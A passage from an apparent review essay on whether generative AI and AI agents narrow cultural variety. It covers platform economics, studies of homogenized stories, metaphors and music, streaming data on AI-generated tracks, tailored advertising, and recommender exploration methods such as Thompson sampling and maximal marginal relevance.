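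The choice of real works in the mix matters as well as their number. Wei and colleagues tried to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at 8 percent or more of the output. An even mix of classes failed when half of the training data was real but succeeded when 80 percent was. A mix weighted towards the endangered classes succeeded with only 33 percent real data and at about two thirds of the cost, though the researchers made up the costs. A music company could similarly pay musicians to record in the styles that retraining was squeezing out.

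### Human and generated work in one market

What people can find also depends on whether human artists keep working. Economists have begun to model platforms that offer both human and generated work, and their predictions depend heavily on how well they assume a generator can match individual tastes.

*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) models a generator that can't fit its output to individual tastes. Each creator either makes a work to their own taste, at a cost, or takes a free random draw from the generator. Viewers can't tell which works are generated. A work earns more when its style has a large audience and few competing works. Ignoring the platform's commission, its earnings are (audience share / share of works)^α, where α is between 0 and 1.

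Suppose 20 percent of the audience wants a niche style, but only 5 percent of the generator's output is in that style, and α is 0.5. If everybody used the generator, a niche work would earn √(0.20/0.05) = 2, and a mainstream work about 0.92. Some niche creators would therefore go back to working by hand, which would lower earnings in the niche. If handmade work costs 0.5, this stops when niche works are about 9 percent of the total. A niche work then earns about 1.47 and an average generated work, which costs nothing to make, earns about 0.97, so the difference just covers the cost of working by hand. Beyond that point, creators would do better to use the generator, so the niche stays short of works for as long as the generator under-produces it. Chaimanowong shows that the mix of works can match the audience's tastes only if the generator's own mix already does. He proposes a bonus for any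 work that earns more than a set amount, which would mostly reward handmade work in neglected styles without anyone having to detect AI.

Luo and colleagues assume the reverse. In their model, consumers are spread along a line of tastes with a human creator at each end, one better than the other. A consumer who buys from a creator loses enjoyment in proportion to the distance between them. The platform's AI matches every taste exactly, and in the main version of the model, consumers can prompt it without effort once it has trained on both creators' work.

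They find that paying creators for training data can leave the weaker creator with no customers. Without these payments, the platform has to keep the price of human work low enough for her to make some sales, because otherwise she would leave and take her data with her. If she gets a share of the AI revenue, she will stay even if she sells nothing, so the platform raises the price of human work and her customers switch to the AI. Both creators earn more than they would without the payments, and the total gain to everyone rises because more people get an exact match, but consumers are worse off because they pay more.

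In this model, every mismatch is a loss, so discovering the cello by accident has no value by assumption. The model also assumes that tastes don't change and that creators with no customers keep supplying useful data. It is useful for studying prices, but it can't show what happens to taste when human work loses its audience. The result also weakens if prompting takes effort, and if it takes enough effort, people go back to buying from creators.

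*Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) is more hopeful about artists. It adapts a standard contest model, in which a competitor's chance of winning rises with their share of the total effort, and concludes that human and generated content can coexist stably. *The Influence of Generative AI on Content Platforms* (Zhang, 2024) predicts that AI will help both the biggest and the most obscure creators, but this prediction follows almost directly from the functions the paper assumes.

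Competition between platforms may not protect variety. In *Market Games for Generative Models*, Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026) study platforms that choose which generator to license. In one of their examples, half of the users get a value of 0.90 from one generator and the other half get 0.80 from another. Two platforms each license a different one, and the average user gets 0.85. When a third generator becomes available, both platforms switch to it because it brings each of them more business. The average falls only slightly, to 0.84, but users who could choose between two generators now get the same one on both platforms. If that generator has a house style, they can't avoid it by switching platforms.

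## Do AI-made items and AI-made choices come out more alike?

If a generator has a house style, the items it makes for different people will be more alike than the works those people would have made or chosen themselves. Researchers have looked for this added similarity in stories, metaphors and music, and in the films and books that AI agents choose for people. They usually find it, but its size depends on what they compare the AI with and on how much of the work people do themselves.

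### Better stories that resemble each other

The best-known experiment is Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024), which used GPT-4, a model from 2023. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote alone, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had access to AI.

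Stories from the five-idea group scored 8.1 percent higher for novelty than stories from people who wrote alone. They also scored 9.0 percent higher for usefulness, which covered how well a story suited its readers and how publishable it seemed. Writers who did badly on a test of verbal creativity gained the most, while the most creative gained almost nothing.

The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser compared each story's embedding with the average of the others in its group, on a scale that goes up to 100. Similarity was 0.87 points higher when writers were offered one GPT-4 idea, and 0.72 points higher when they were offered five, than when people worked alone. Scores for the stories written alone spanned 8.1 points. The shift is small, but GPT-4 gave each writer only a few sentences.

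A story can be novel by itself and still add little variety. Suppose GPT-4 suggests a talking map as a story idea to fifty writers. A reader of one story may find it original, but the fifty together are less varied than fifty ordinary stories about lost dogs, school plays and broken friendships. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, argue that much of the disagreement about AI and culture comes from confusing the novelty of single works with the diversity of a population of works.

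The gap is larger when AI does all the work. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites research by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays added about two to eight times as much to collective diversity as essays by GPT-4. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a reanalysis of ideas for new toys, in which 6 percent of ChatGPT's ideas were unique, compared with 100 percent of people's. These percentages depend on how similar two ideas must be to count as the same, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

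### Many models, one river

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested whether different language models also give similar answers. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests, based on what real people had asked a chatbot, and collected 50 answers to each request. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 answers was above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared time to a river.

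Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on what it is compared with. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be much closer. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore looked at answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of them scored above 0.8. In the original data, 61 percent of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to add variety. So answering the same request explains part of the reported sameness, but not all of it.

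Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. The comparison was to a river in 80.5 percent of 750 answers from 15 newer models, and in 90.2 percent of 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. Both shares are high, but time was among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

Neither study shows whether people would give more varied answers. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so people might favour it too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with people recruited online, but they suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions, so they didn't use the responses as a baseline.

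### Generated music

In *MADlibs*, Keating, Schaffer and colleagues (2026) tested the open text-to-music models MusicGen, ACE-Step and DiffRhythm. They prompted each model in five ways, ranging from a blank prompt to random sentences built from words people use to describe music, and generated 10,000 instrumental tracks per model with each method. The average embedding distance between two tracks (lower means more alike) was 0.52 for DiffRhythm, 0.42 for MusicGen and 0.33 for ACE-Step, compared with 0.61 for a collection of human recordings.

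More varied prompts barely changed the range of music. Switching prompting methods typically changed features such as key, tempo and instruments roughly a quarter to a third as much as switching models did. Each model had its own defaults. ACE-Step, for example, rarely produced synthesizers or electric guitars and hardly ever used certain keys. It was also the newest of the three models and followed prompts most closely, so a model can get better at following prompts while its output as a whole stays narrow.

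The human recordings came from a freely licensed catalogue, and many people made them with different equipment. Some of their extra variety may therefore be in the sound quality and not in the music. The generated music also varied in tempo at least as much as the human recordings did, so it wasn't narrower in every way. Still, the results suggest that listeners could get more variety by switching between music models, because the models' defaults differ. Switching between text models would help less if Jiang and colleagues are right.

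### Why outputs converge

One likely cause is that models learn from much the same data. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share data sources or train on text from each other's models, but the researchers couldn't check this because companies keep the details secret.

Another explanation is that developers tune models to please the average rater. If 60 percent of raters prefer a pop version of a song and 40 percent prefer a jazz version, a generator tuned to a single reward will make pop for everyone. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments, with 25 people judging each example. Reward models matched these judgments less well when people disagreed with each other, as one would expect if the models learn a consensus. This doesn't prove that tuning caused the sameness, but *More Is Not More* (2026) cites several studies in which tuning on preferences narrowed a model's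 output, and others in which the standard chat format did. The narrowing can be hard to notice. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes research in which tuning models to follow instructions made their vocabulary more varied but their sentence structures and meanings less varied.

Users also leave many details out of their prompts. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a photorealistic robot relaxing under a tree. The model has to guess what kind of robot and what kind of tree. If it makes the same guesses for everyone, people who had different pictures in mind get similar images.

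Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, explain why sensible people might accept those guesses. In their model, each person has a preference, such as how fast a lullaby should be, and preferences follow a bell curve. The AI knows the curve but not where a particular person is on it. The person sends a message s about what they want, and the AI produces

output = w × s + (1 − w) × average preference

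The weight w is 0 if the person explains nothing and rises towards 1 as they put more effort into explaining. Each person weighs that effort against the squared distance between the output and what they wanted. They can also do the work themselves, which takes a fixed amount of effort and gives them exactly what they want.

Suppose preferences have a standard deviation of 1, giving the AI each unit of information takes 1 unit of effort, and working alone takes 1.2. Someone whose preference is 0.8 above the average accepts the default, because explaining isn't worth the effort. Someone at 2 does explain, and gets an output of about 1.6 on average. Someone at 3 works alone. The person at 0.8 therefore ends up further from what they wanted than the person at 2, whose preference is much more unusual. Castro and colleagues prove that, in general, people with moderately unusual preferences lose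 the most. They also prove that when everyone uses the AI, outputs vary less than preferences do, even though more information would fix any error this AI makes.

The problem gets worse if the next AI trains on these outputs. The new AI is fitted to preferences close to the average, so getting anything else takes more effort, and more people give up. If everyone has to use the AI and all preferences lie within some fixed distance of the average, all outputs become identical after a finite number of rounds of retraining. Some variety always survives if people can work without the AI, because those with the rarest preferences keep adding their own work to the training data. In the retraining loops described earlier, sameness arises instead because people pick favourites.

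The theory reduces taste to a single number, and real users can often get a better result by writing one more short sentence. Some evidence suggests that people stop early, though. Writers in Doshi and Hauser's study could request up to five ideas but asked for only 2.55 on average, although they may have stopped because they already liked what they had.

### Agents that choose for people

An AI agent can choose a film for someone and play it. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) compared people's own choices with those of a generic agent, which had no information about the person, and a personalized agent, which had a profile of them.

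Their first study used the Facebook pages that 1,000 Americans followed. GPT-4o chose between two pages that a person already followed, for about 42 pairs per person. The baseline was a random pick from each pair. The personalized agent received the person's age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts.

In the second study, 348 participants each picked 10 to 15 titles from each of three catalogues, one of 150 films, one of 150 books and one of 150 podcasts. They made 12,097 choices in all. Agents running on GPT-5-mini then picked the same number of titles from the same catalogues. The personalized agent had a 20-line summary of the person's ChatGPT history.

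Matz and colleagues called a choice distinctive if few other people shared it, and measured the variety of each person's choices in several ways. The table gives differences from the human comparison in standard deviations.

| | Generic agent | Personalized agent |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook pages: distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| Facebook pages: spread over topics | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| Films, books and podcasts: distinctiveness | −2.20 | +0.74 |
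| Films, books and podcasts: spread over categories | +0.29 | no clear difference |
| Films, books and podcasts: distance between titles | +0.29 | −0.18 |

In the second study, the generic agent picked well-known titles from many genres, so each person's list was broad but much like everyone else's. The personalized agent picked less popular titles that were more similar to one another. The same trade-off appeared in Spotify's podcast experiment when personalized lists replaced lists of hits. A profile therefore changed the kind of narrowing rather than simply reducing it.

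The first study looks worse for agents partly because of its design. The person had already chosen both pages in every pair, so the agent couldn't introduce anything new. The second study is closer to how people would use an agent.

The agent's choices were also less distinctive and less varied when it picked titles one at a time instead of all at once, and when its profile consisted of titles the person had picked instead of a summary of their ChatGPT history. A record of someone's favourite films is better evidence of their taste, but it also gives the agent a narrower idea of what to pick.

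Handing over the decision seems to have made more difference than getting advice. Participants saw catalogues either in random order or as ranked by a generic or personalized version of ChatGPT. The order had almost no effect on how distinctive or varied their choices were. But 150 titles are few enough to browse, and people might rely on the order much more in a catalogue of millions.

Agents that search the web could also make increasingly similar choices if they read articles based on earlier AI answers. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* reports on simulations of this by the company Graphite. Graphite asked models for things like the best restaurant in San Francisco, turned the answers into articles, and let the models consult those articles in the next round. The recommendations became more alike. The simulations show that this loop is possible, but not that it is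 happening in real searches. Graphite also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it advises businesses on their visibility in AI search.

### Does personalization cure sameness?

The rise in distinctiveness with personalized agents is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the agents kept people's choices different from one another. Matz and colleagues measured how unpopular the chosen titles were, so an agent that picked the same obscure film for everyone could score well. Measuring how much people's lists overlapped would be more informative.

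The profiles also poorly captured how adventurous each person was. People who chose unusual or varied titles were generally no more likely to get such titles from their agents. The main exception was agents given the titles the person had picked, especially when the agents chose a whole list at once. There may be a conflict, because the profile that best preserved differences between people also narrowed their choices more.

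Most tests of generated items measure only how well the item fits the person. The system in *Personalize at Test Time* (Hu, 2026) learned real users' preferences from pairs of images they had compared. It scores every image on 50 visual dimensions and weights those dimensions separately for each user. It correctly predicted about 77 percent of choices it hadn't seen, where guessing would get 50 percent. Using the weights to steer an image generator brought its images closer to each user's preferences.

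A generator can fit each person's taste and still make similar items for different people. Suppose it makes a metal song for Ana and a jazz song for Ben, and gives both the same glossy production and the same chorus after 40 seconds. Each prefers their own song, so the generator passes a test of fit, but the two songs are more alike than the records Ana and Ben would have picked themselves. The items made for one person may also be too alike. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026), which develops a compact way to personalize language models, warns against reducing a user with several plausible preferences to one narrow pattern, and leaves output diversity to future work.

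*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulates writing styles and suggests that personalization could, in principle, keep them diverse. In the simulation, a shared model pulls all writers towards one norm, while personalized models keep their styles more distinct the more personalized the models are. With full personalization, diversity ended at 0.171, close to its starting value of about 0.175. It dipped first because every writer's model started from the same base and took time to learn. But this result follows from assuming that a fully personalized model eventually learns its writer's preferred style.

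Real models may fall short of that. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) describes "persona collapse", in which models given personas that should make them behave differently end up behaving alike. Similarly, the music models in MADlibs produced much the same range of music from very different prompts. If a platform prompts the generator with each listener's profile, listeners with different profiles may also get similar music.

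Answering this question requires a test that measures, for the same items, how well they fit each person's taste and how much they differ between people. Researchers could generate songs for a few hundred listeners from their real histories, then check in a blind test whether listeners prefer their own songs to songs made for a stranger. They could also check whether the generated songs differ as much between listeners as the human-made songs those listeners play. If listeners preferred their own songs but the generated songs were more alike than the human-made ones, personalization would have pleased people without preventing sameness.

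### What raises variety

AI assistance doesn't always make work more alike. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) asked people to write very short stories and suggest creative scientific hypotheses, such as why stars might be vanishing one by one. They collected 50 answers per task for each way of dividing the work between person and AI. People working alone blamed the vanishing stars on aliens, a cloud, or an artist erasing an illusion. Three sample answers from the AI alone all involved dark matter.

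Variety fell most when people copied the AI's answer. But when the AI supplied ideas and people wrote the answers, hypotheses were more varied than those of people working alone, and stories were only slightly less varied. Variety was lower when people supplied the ideas and the AI wrote the answers than when the roles were reversed.

It also matters how many people use the AI. If a share x of people use it, the average distance between two works is

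D(x) = (1 − x)² × D_H + x² × D_A + 2x(1 − x) × D_HA

Here D_H is the average distance between two works made without AI, D_A between two works made with it, and D_HA between one of each. Suppose these are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.70. Variety is 0.60 if nobody uses the AI, rises to 0.63 if a third of people do, and falls to 0.50 if everyone does. A few AI-assisted works add variety because they differ from what people make alone, even if they resemble each other. Several of the curves that Nguyen and colleagues calculated also peaked at partial adoption. They produced these curves by mixing works from separate groups, though, so they didn't observe how people respond as AI spreads.

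In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) tested longer work by having 285 students write one 1,000-word story alone and another with ChatGPT 3.5. One group could only approve or reject what the AI produced at each stage, a second planned the story and left the drafting to the AI, and a third worked with the AI throughout. The first group's stories covered a narrower range of genres and were more alike in content. Those students were also less satisfied, and readers rated their stories lower than the third group's. Approving or rejecting drafts didn't save time compared with the other two methods.

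The two studies seem to disagree about whether people should do the planning or the writing themselves, perhaps because the works differed in length. In a story of three to five sentences, the wording makes up much of what an embedding captures, while in 1,000 words the plot matters more. In both studies, the results were most alike when people did little more than accept the AI's work.

People can also vary the AI. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced their single model with a mixture of five models and many personas, variety rose in most of their set-ups. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) also reports that varied personas can increase variety. Nguyen and colleagues changed the models and personas together, so their result doesn't show which helped. The distinction matters because Jiang and colleagues warn that different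 models may be too alike for mixing them to help much.

Rewording a prompt takes less work but adds less variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Embeddings of the answers became more varied, and among answers that a language model could sort by idea, the most common idea's share fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent with the strongest rewordings. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could easily be chance. In music, *VidTune* (2026) tested a tool that expands one prompt into several variations. It found no significant gain in variety overall, though short prompts benefited somewhat because they left more to vary than longer ones did.

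Developers could also train the AI on a mix of preferences in which unusual ones are more common than in the population, which can help in the model by Castro and colleagues. People with common preferences lose little or nothing, because most of them accept the default anyway, while people with unusual ones need less effort to get what they want. The theory also supports making it easier for people to express what they want. In Kellogg Insight's *The Big Trade-off at the Heart of Generative AI* (2023), Martin suggests that an AI could offer two contrasting versions instead of one. With a single click, the user could then tell it something they hadn't thought to say.

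## How much tailored generated content do people consume?

The effect of generated items on taste also depends on how many of them people consume, and most published statistics are for items that weren't tailored to anyone. For example, if someone uploads a generated song to a streaming service and 10,000 people listen to it, they all hear the same song.

Streaming services publish a good deal about generated songs that anyone can play. Much less is public about content generated at a person's request. The best evidence on content that platforms generate without being asked comes from advertising.

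### Generated songs that anyone can play

In *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, a company statement from the streaming service Deezer, Wendel (2026) reports that fully AI-generated tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams, although nearly 90,000 arrive every day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days. Uploads of AI-generated tracks rose from 10,000 to 75,000 a day in just over a year, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026).

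AI music's share of uploads and its share of streams have different denominators. Uploads are new, while streams cover the whole catalogue, including decades of famous songs. Most new songs by unknown human musicians also get few plays, so a small share of streams doesn't by itself show that hardly anyone wants AI music. A fairer comparison would take the AI and human tracks uploaded in one month, leave out artists who already had an audience, and count each group's plays over the next year.

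Deezer found that up to 85 percent of streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that someone manipulated the play counts, typically to collect royalties. Across the whole catalogue, 8 percent of streams were fraudulent, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). If the 85 percent still holds, genuine plays of AI tracks make up between 0.15 and 0.45 percent of all streams.

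That estimate could be too low, because it includes only tracks that Deezer detects. The company reports that its tool misses about 2 in 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. But the tool relies on traces that particular generators leave in the sound, and according to Michigan Public (2025), Deezer's researchers acknowledged that people can get around it. The count also leaves out songs that are only partly AI-made. These may be common, since musicians on Spotify submit tens of thousands of credits a day disclosing how they used AI.

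The biggest problem with using the 1 to 3 percent share to measure demand is that Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, which the company says is why the share is low. People who let Deezer choose their music would therefore rarely hear an AI track, even one they would have enjoyed.

Some generated music can find an audience if people come across it through recommendations or playlists. NPR's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) describes The Velvet Sundown, an AI project that posed as a human band in the summer of 2025 and collected millions of streams within weeks. Its songs appeared in Spotify's Discover Weekly and in other people's playlists with hundreds of thousands of followers. But one famous case can't show how often this would happen, and people who leave a playlist running may not have liked the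 songs much.

Spotify has since made such cases less likely. In August 2026 it announced an "AI Persona" badge for artists whose public identity appears to be an AI-generated photorealistic person. By default, Spotify leaves these artists out of editorial and algorithmic recommendations, though it can still recommend their music to listeners who follow them. The badges began to appear in mid-September, starting with artists above a certain audience size, since they account for most of the profiles people visit.

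Spotify's AI persona badge is based on the artist's name and face, so the number of badges is a poor guide to the amount of AI music on the platform. Spotify's *AI Persona Badging* explains that a badged artist may release entirely human-made music. Someone who generates every song but uses a drawing of a cat as a profile picture would apparently not get a badge.

Spotify's spam figures are no better for this purpose. According to Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026), the company has removed more than 75 million spammy tracks and taken over 50 million slop and spam tracks out of recommendations. Spotify looks for duplicates, mass uploads and artificially short tracks as well as AI, so some of these tracks may not be AI-made.

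The streaming service Tidal is going further and will reject and remove tracks generated entirely by AI from December 9, 2026. Telecompaper's *Tidal bans music track submissions generated entirely by AI* reports that these tracks made up 43 percent of deliveries over 90 days. Tidal expects to remove 29 million tracks, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Tidal is banning AI-generated music entirely*. After that, AI music's share of listening on Tidal should be close to zero, regardless of what subscribers would have chosen.

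### A test of demoting AI-heavy accounts

An experiment that changes how much AI content people see is better evidence than a count of streams. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The paper's detector checked every post with more than 500 views, millions of posts a day, and Meta used the results to find accounts that posted AI content excessively. Meta then demoted these accounts, except those with high engagement, in the recommendations of new users and "marginal" users, presumably people who visit rarely.

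After six weeks, marginal users were viewing 0.21 percent more posts than a comparison group, or about two more per 1,000. Sessions among young adults rose by a similarly small 0.22 percent.

The result doesn't establish that people prefer less AI content, because Meta demoted only AI-heavy accounts that already had low engagement. Demoting unengaging accounts would probably increase viewing even if humans had made every post. Meta could test this by demoting equally unengaging human accounts for another random group. If viewing rose just as much, the AI content would not have been the problem. Meta also exempted AI-heavy accounts with higher engagement, which suggests that some held people's attention well enough for Meta to want to keep them.

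In an internal evaluation, about 11 percent of the posts the detector flagged were not AI-generated, according to the researchers' labels, and it missed about 15 percent of the AI-generated posts. Combining many posts from each account would reduce the effect of these errors. The test still has little bearing on items made for one person, because the accounts were posting for whoever saw them.

### Items people ask for

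People who request an item have at least shown that they want it, but streaming data can miss what they request. If a woman makes a birthday song with a generator such as Suno and plays it to her family from her phone, Deezer's figures don't include it because the song never reaches Deezer. Streaming data could therefore show almost no listening to AI music even if many people were listening to songs they had requested.

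The Sora app is the best-known attempt to build a social product around videos generated on request. OpenAI launched it at the end of September 2025, at first by invitation. People described a short video, the app generated it, and they could post it to a shared feed. They could also put themselves or consenting friends into a scene. Bill Peebles, who led the Sora team, said the app passed a million downloads in less than five days. In March 2026 OpenAI announced it would close the app.

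Neither the downloads nor the closure shows how much tailored video people watched. People may download a new app out of curiosity and try it only once. A better measure would be how many people were still requesting videos three months later, and how often they rewatched them.

Sora users could also both request videos and watch other people's, and a single usage figure would not separate the two. If Maya requests a video of her dog conducting an orchestra, the video is tailored to her, but the 5,000 strangers who watch it in the feed are watching a shared item, much as they would on TikTok. If people spent most of their time on the app scrolling, Sora was mainly a new source of videos for a recommender to choose from.

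The same is true of Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos that Meta introduced in its Meta AI app in September 2025. Users can make a video or alter one they find, but someone who only scrolls sees videos that other people requested.

### Items made without a request

Meta has also tried generating content that nobody requested. In September 2024 it announced a test of "Imagined for you" images in Facebook and Instagram feeds. Its AI would generate them from a person's interests or from current trends, and some could include the person's own face. People may have ignored the images, so judging demand would require data on how often they lingered on them or hid them, compared with ordinary posts in the same place.

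Advertising provides better data because platforms measure it closely. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, has tested rewriting the titles of adverts that appear in search results, which is much cheaper than generating video ads as Kuaishou does. *HLLM-Creator* (Chen, Ran and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which Douyin's owner, ByteDance, built.

One language model represents each advert a person has clicked as a vector, and a second combines the vectors into a summary of the person's interests. A third model rewrites the advertiser's title to suit those interests. For a user who cares about quality of life, it might stress that an appliance is healthy and smart, and leave out its low price. It may also address a group directly, for example by calling a product a must-have for office workers.

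The titles are tailored to groups of users rather than to individuals. Douyin has hundreds of millions of users and millions of adverts, so writing a separate title for every pair would be impractical. Even 100 million users and a million adverts would require 100 trillion titles. Chen and colleagues instead sorted users into 256 groups and wrote titles for only the few groups most likely to respond to each advert. At five groups per advert, a million adverts would need five million titles. If the 100 million users were spread evenly across the groups, each title would be written for about 390,000 people.

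The platform generates the titles in advance and adds them to the existing candidates for each advert, and a selection step then picks one. In a randomized test, adding the personalized titles raised the platform's advertiser score, an internal measure, by 0.476 percent. A measure that multiplies purchases and other conversions by what advertisers bid for them rose by 0.297 percent.

Chen and colleagues also looked at the adverts for which a personalized title was selected, and compared them with the same adverts carrying the best non-personalized title. Click-through was 1.789 percent higher with the personalized titles, or about 1,018 clicks for every 1,000 with the others. Some of the comparison titles were also written by AI, and some of those took the user's search into account, so the gain comes mostly from adding information about the user's interests.

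Personalization seemed far more effective when a language model judged the titles. GPT-4.1 rated the personalized title better than one based only on the advert and the search in 59.8 percent of comparisons, and worse in 17.2 percent. This result isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure, but the contrast is a reason to be wary of claims about tailored content that rely on a model to judge what users would like.

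The model's judgments also suggest that individual titles would add little. Titles written for each user won against titles written for the 256 groups only 5.4 percentage points more often than they lost. Much of the benefit of tailoring may therefore come from a rough idea of who someone is.

These results show that tailored text can work commercially without anyone requesting it. They are much weaker evidence about cultural taste. The product behind the title is the same for everyone, like the films behind Netflix's personalized thumbnails, and people click because they want the product. They don't read advert titles for pleasure, so they can't get bored with them the way they get bored with a style of music.

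### What low uptake could mean

People may not want generated culture. In a survey of 9,000 adults in eight countries that Deezer (2025) commissioned, 40 percent of streaming users said they would skip fully AI-generated music and 45 percent wanted to filter it out, though 66 percent of those surveyed said they would try it at least once. NPR cites a study by the entertainment data company Luminate that found interest in AI music falling, especially among younger listeners. People's answers may depend on what kind of music they picture. Someone who objects to fake bands may still be happy to ask for a silly song about a retiring colleague.

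Poor quality is another possible reason, though the survey gives some evidence against it for music. After hearing two AI songs and one human song, 97 percent of people couldn't tell which were which. Flipping a coin for each song would get all three right one time in eight, so people did worse than chance. They may have shared some wrong idea of what AI music sounds like, or the songs may have been unusually misleading, but it is hard to know from only three songs. Listeners may also find a song forgettable even if they can't tell that it's AI. For video, demand for the tools of 2025 is a poor guide to demand for later ones.

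Generation time and cost limit how much tailored content platforms offer. Douyin's system took around five hours to update its titles, though each is only a line of text, and generating video is much slower. A company may also close an app that people enjoy if generating each video costs more than the viewer brings in. Sora's closure is therefore weak evidence about demand, and cheaper generation could make such apps profitable even if people's preferences stayed the same.

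People may also want songs and shows their friends know, and content made for one person can't offer that. Few people discuss the rain sounds they fall asleep to, but many watch a series partly to talk about it at work the next day. If this wish for shared content is the main obstacle, tailored generation should spread first in background music, and tailored films should stay rare even when they are cheap and good.

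A streaming service could test several of these explanations at once by replacing one in twenty recommended songs for volunteers who had agreed to hear some generated music. Some would get songs generated from their listening history, and others would get songs by unknown human artists. Half of each group would see a label showing how the song was made. If people skipped the generated songs only when they saw the label, they would be objecting to the songs' origin rather than their sound. The service could then let some volunteers send the songs to friends and see whether those volunteers played them more.

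## Which ways of building exploration into a system work, and what do they cost?

Exploration means showing items whose appeal to the user is uncertain. Nearly all the evidence on it comes from recommenders that pick existing items. Most methods help a platform learn what someone likes or find an audience for new works, but a method that does either well may do little to widen a person's taste.

### Random slots and uncertainty

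The simplest method fills a small share of slots with random items. Suppose a listener finishes half of the songs that a recommender picks for her, but only one in twenty random songs. If 5 percent of her songs are random, she finishes 47.75 percent of all her songs instead of 50 percent, a drop of about 4.5 percent in finished plays. Much of that loss is avoidable, because the system could already predict that she would skip most of the random songs.

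Thompson sampling concentrates exploration on the items whose appeal is most uncertain. The system keeps a range of plausible values for each item's appeal, draws one value at random from each range and ranks the items by those draws. Suppose it estimates that a listener has a 0.60 chance of finishing a jazz track, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a 0.50 chance of finishing an aria, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The aria ranks higher in about 16 percent of draws. If more data halve the aria's standard deviation but leave its estimate at 0.50, that share falls to about 3 percent.

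Upper confidence bounds work without random draws. The system ranks items by

prediction + c × standard deviation

where c sets how much it favours uncertain items. With c = 2, the aria scores 0.70 and the jazz track 0.64, so the listener gets the aria. Once the aria's standard deviation has halved, it scores 0.60 and the jazz track wins.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, added Thompson sampling to a Google short-video recommender that serves billions of people. A neural network turns each pairing of a user and a video into a vector φ, and the variance of the prediction is

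σ² φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ

σ² sets the overall noise, and the matrix Σ accumulates the vectors of past examples. The variance is therefore small for pairings that resemble many earlier ones and large for unusual ones. The system inverts Σ once per training run because inverting it after every example would take too much computing.

### Re-ranking for variety

A platform can also take the scores from an ordinary recommender and choose a more varied list. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) builds the list one item at a time. At each step it adds the item with the highest value of

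λ × score(i) − (1 − λ) × max sim(i, j)

where the maximum is the similarity to the closest item already on the list. A λ of 1 ignores variety altogether.

Suppose 70 percent of a listener's past plays are jazz and 30 percent are metal, and the system has to pick three songs from five. A song's score is the chance that she will play it. Two jazz songs have a similarity of 0.9, jazz and metal 0.2, jazz and folk 0.3, and metal and folk 0.1. With λ = 0.7, the first pick is the song with the highest score, jazz A. The other values are:

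| Song | Score | Value for second pick | Value for third pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz A | 0.90 | already on the list | already on the list |
| Jazz B | 0.88 | 0.35 | **0.35** |
| Jazz C | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Metal | 0.70 | **0.43** | already on the list |
| Folk | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

For example, the metal song's value for the second pick is 0.7 × 0.70 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.43. The final list has two jazz songs and one metal song. She would play 2.48 of them on average, 6 percent fewer than the 2.64 she would play if the system had ranked by score alone and picked three jazz songs. With λ = 0.5, the folk song replaces jazz B and the loss is 20 percent. The loss could be smaller or disappear if she only wanted one song, because a mixed list is more likely to include one that suits her mood.

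A determinantal point process judges a whole set at once. It puts the items' scores and similarities into a table and calculates the table's determinant, which is close to zero when the items are redundant. For two items, the determinant is

score₁² × score₂² × (1 − similarity²)

Jazz A and jazz B score 0.12 as a pair, while jazz A and the metal song score 0.38, about three times as high. With larger sets, the method can also detect a song that blends two others on the list without being very close to either, which MMR would miss.

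### Calibration

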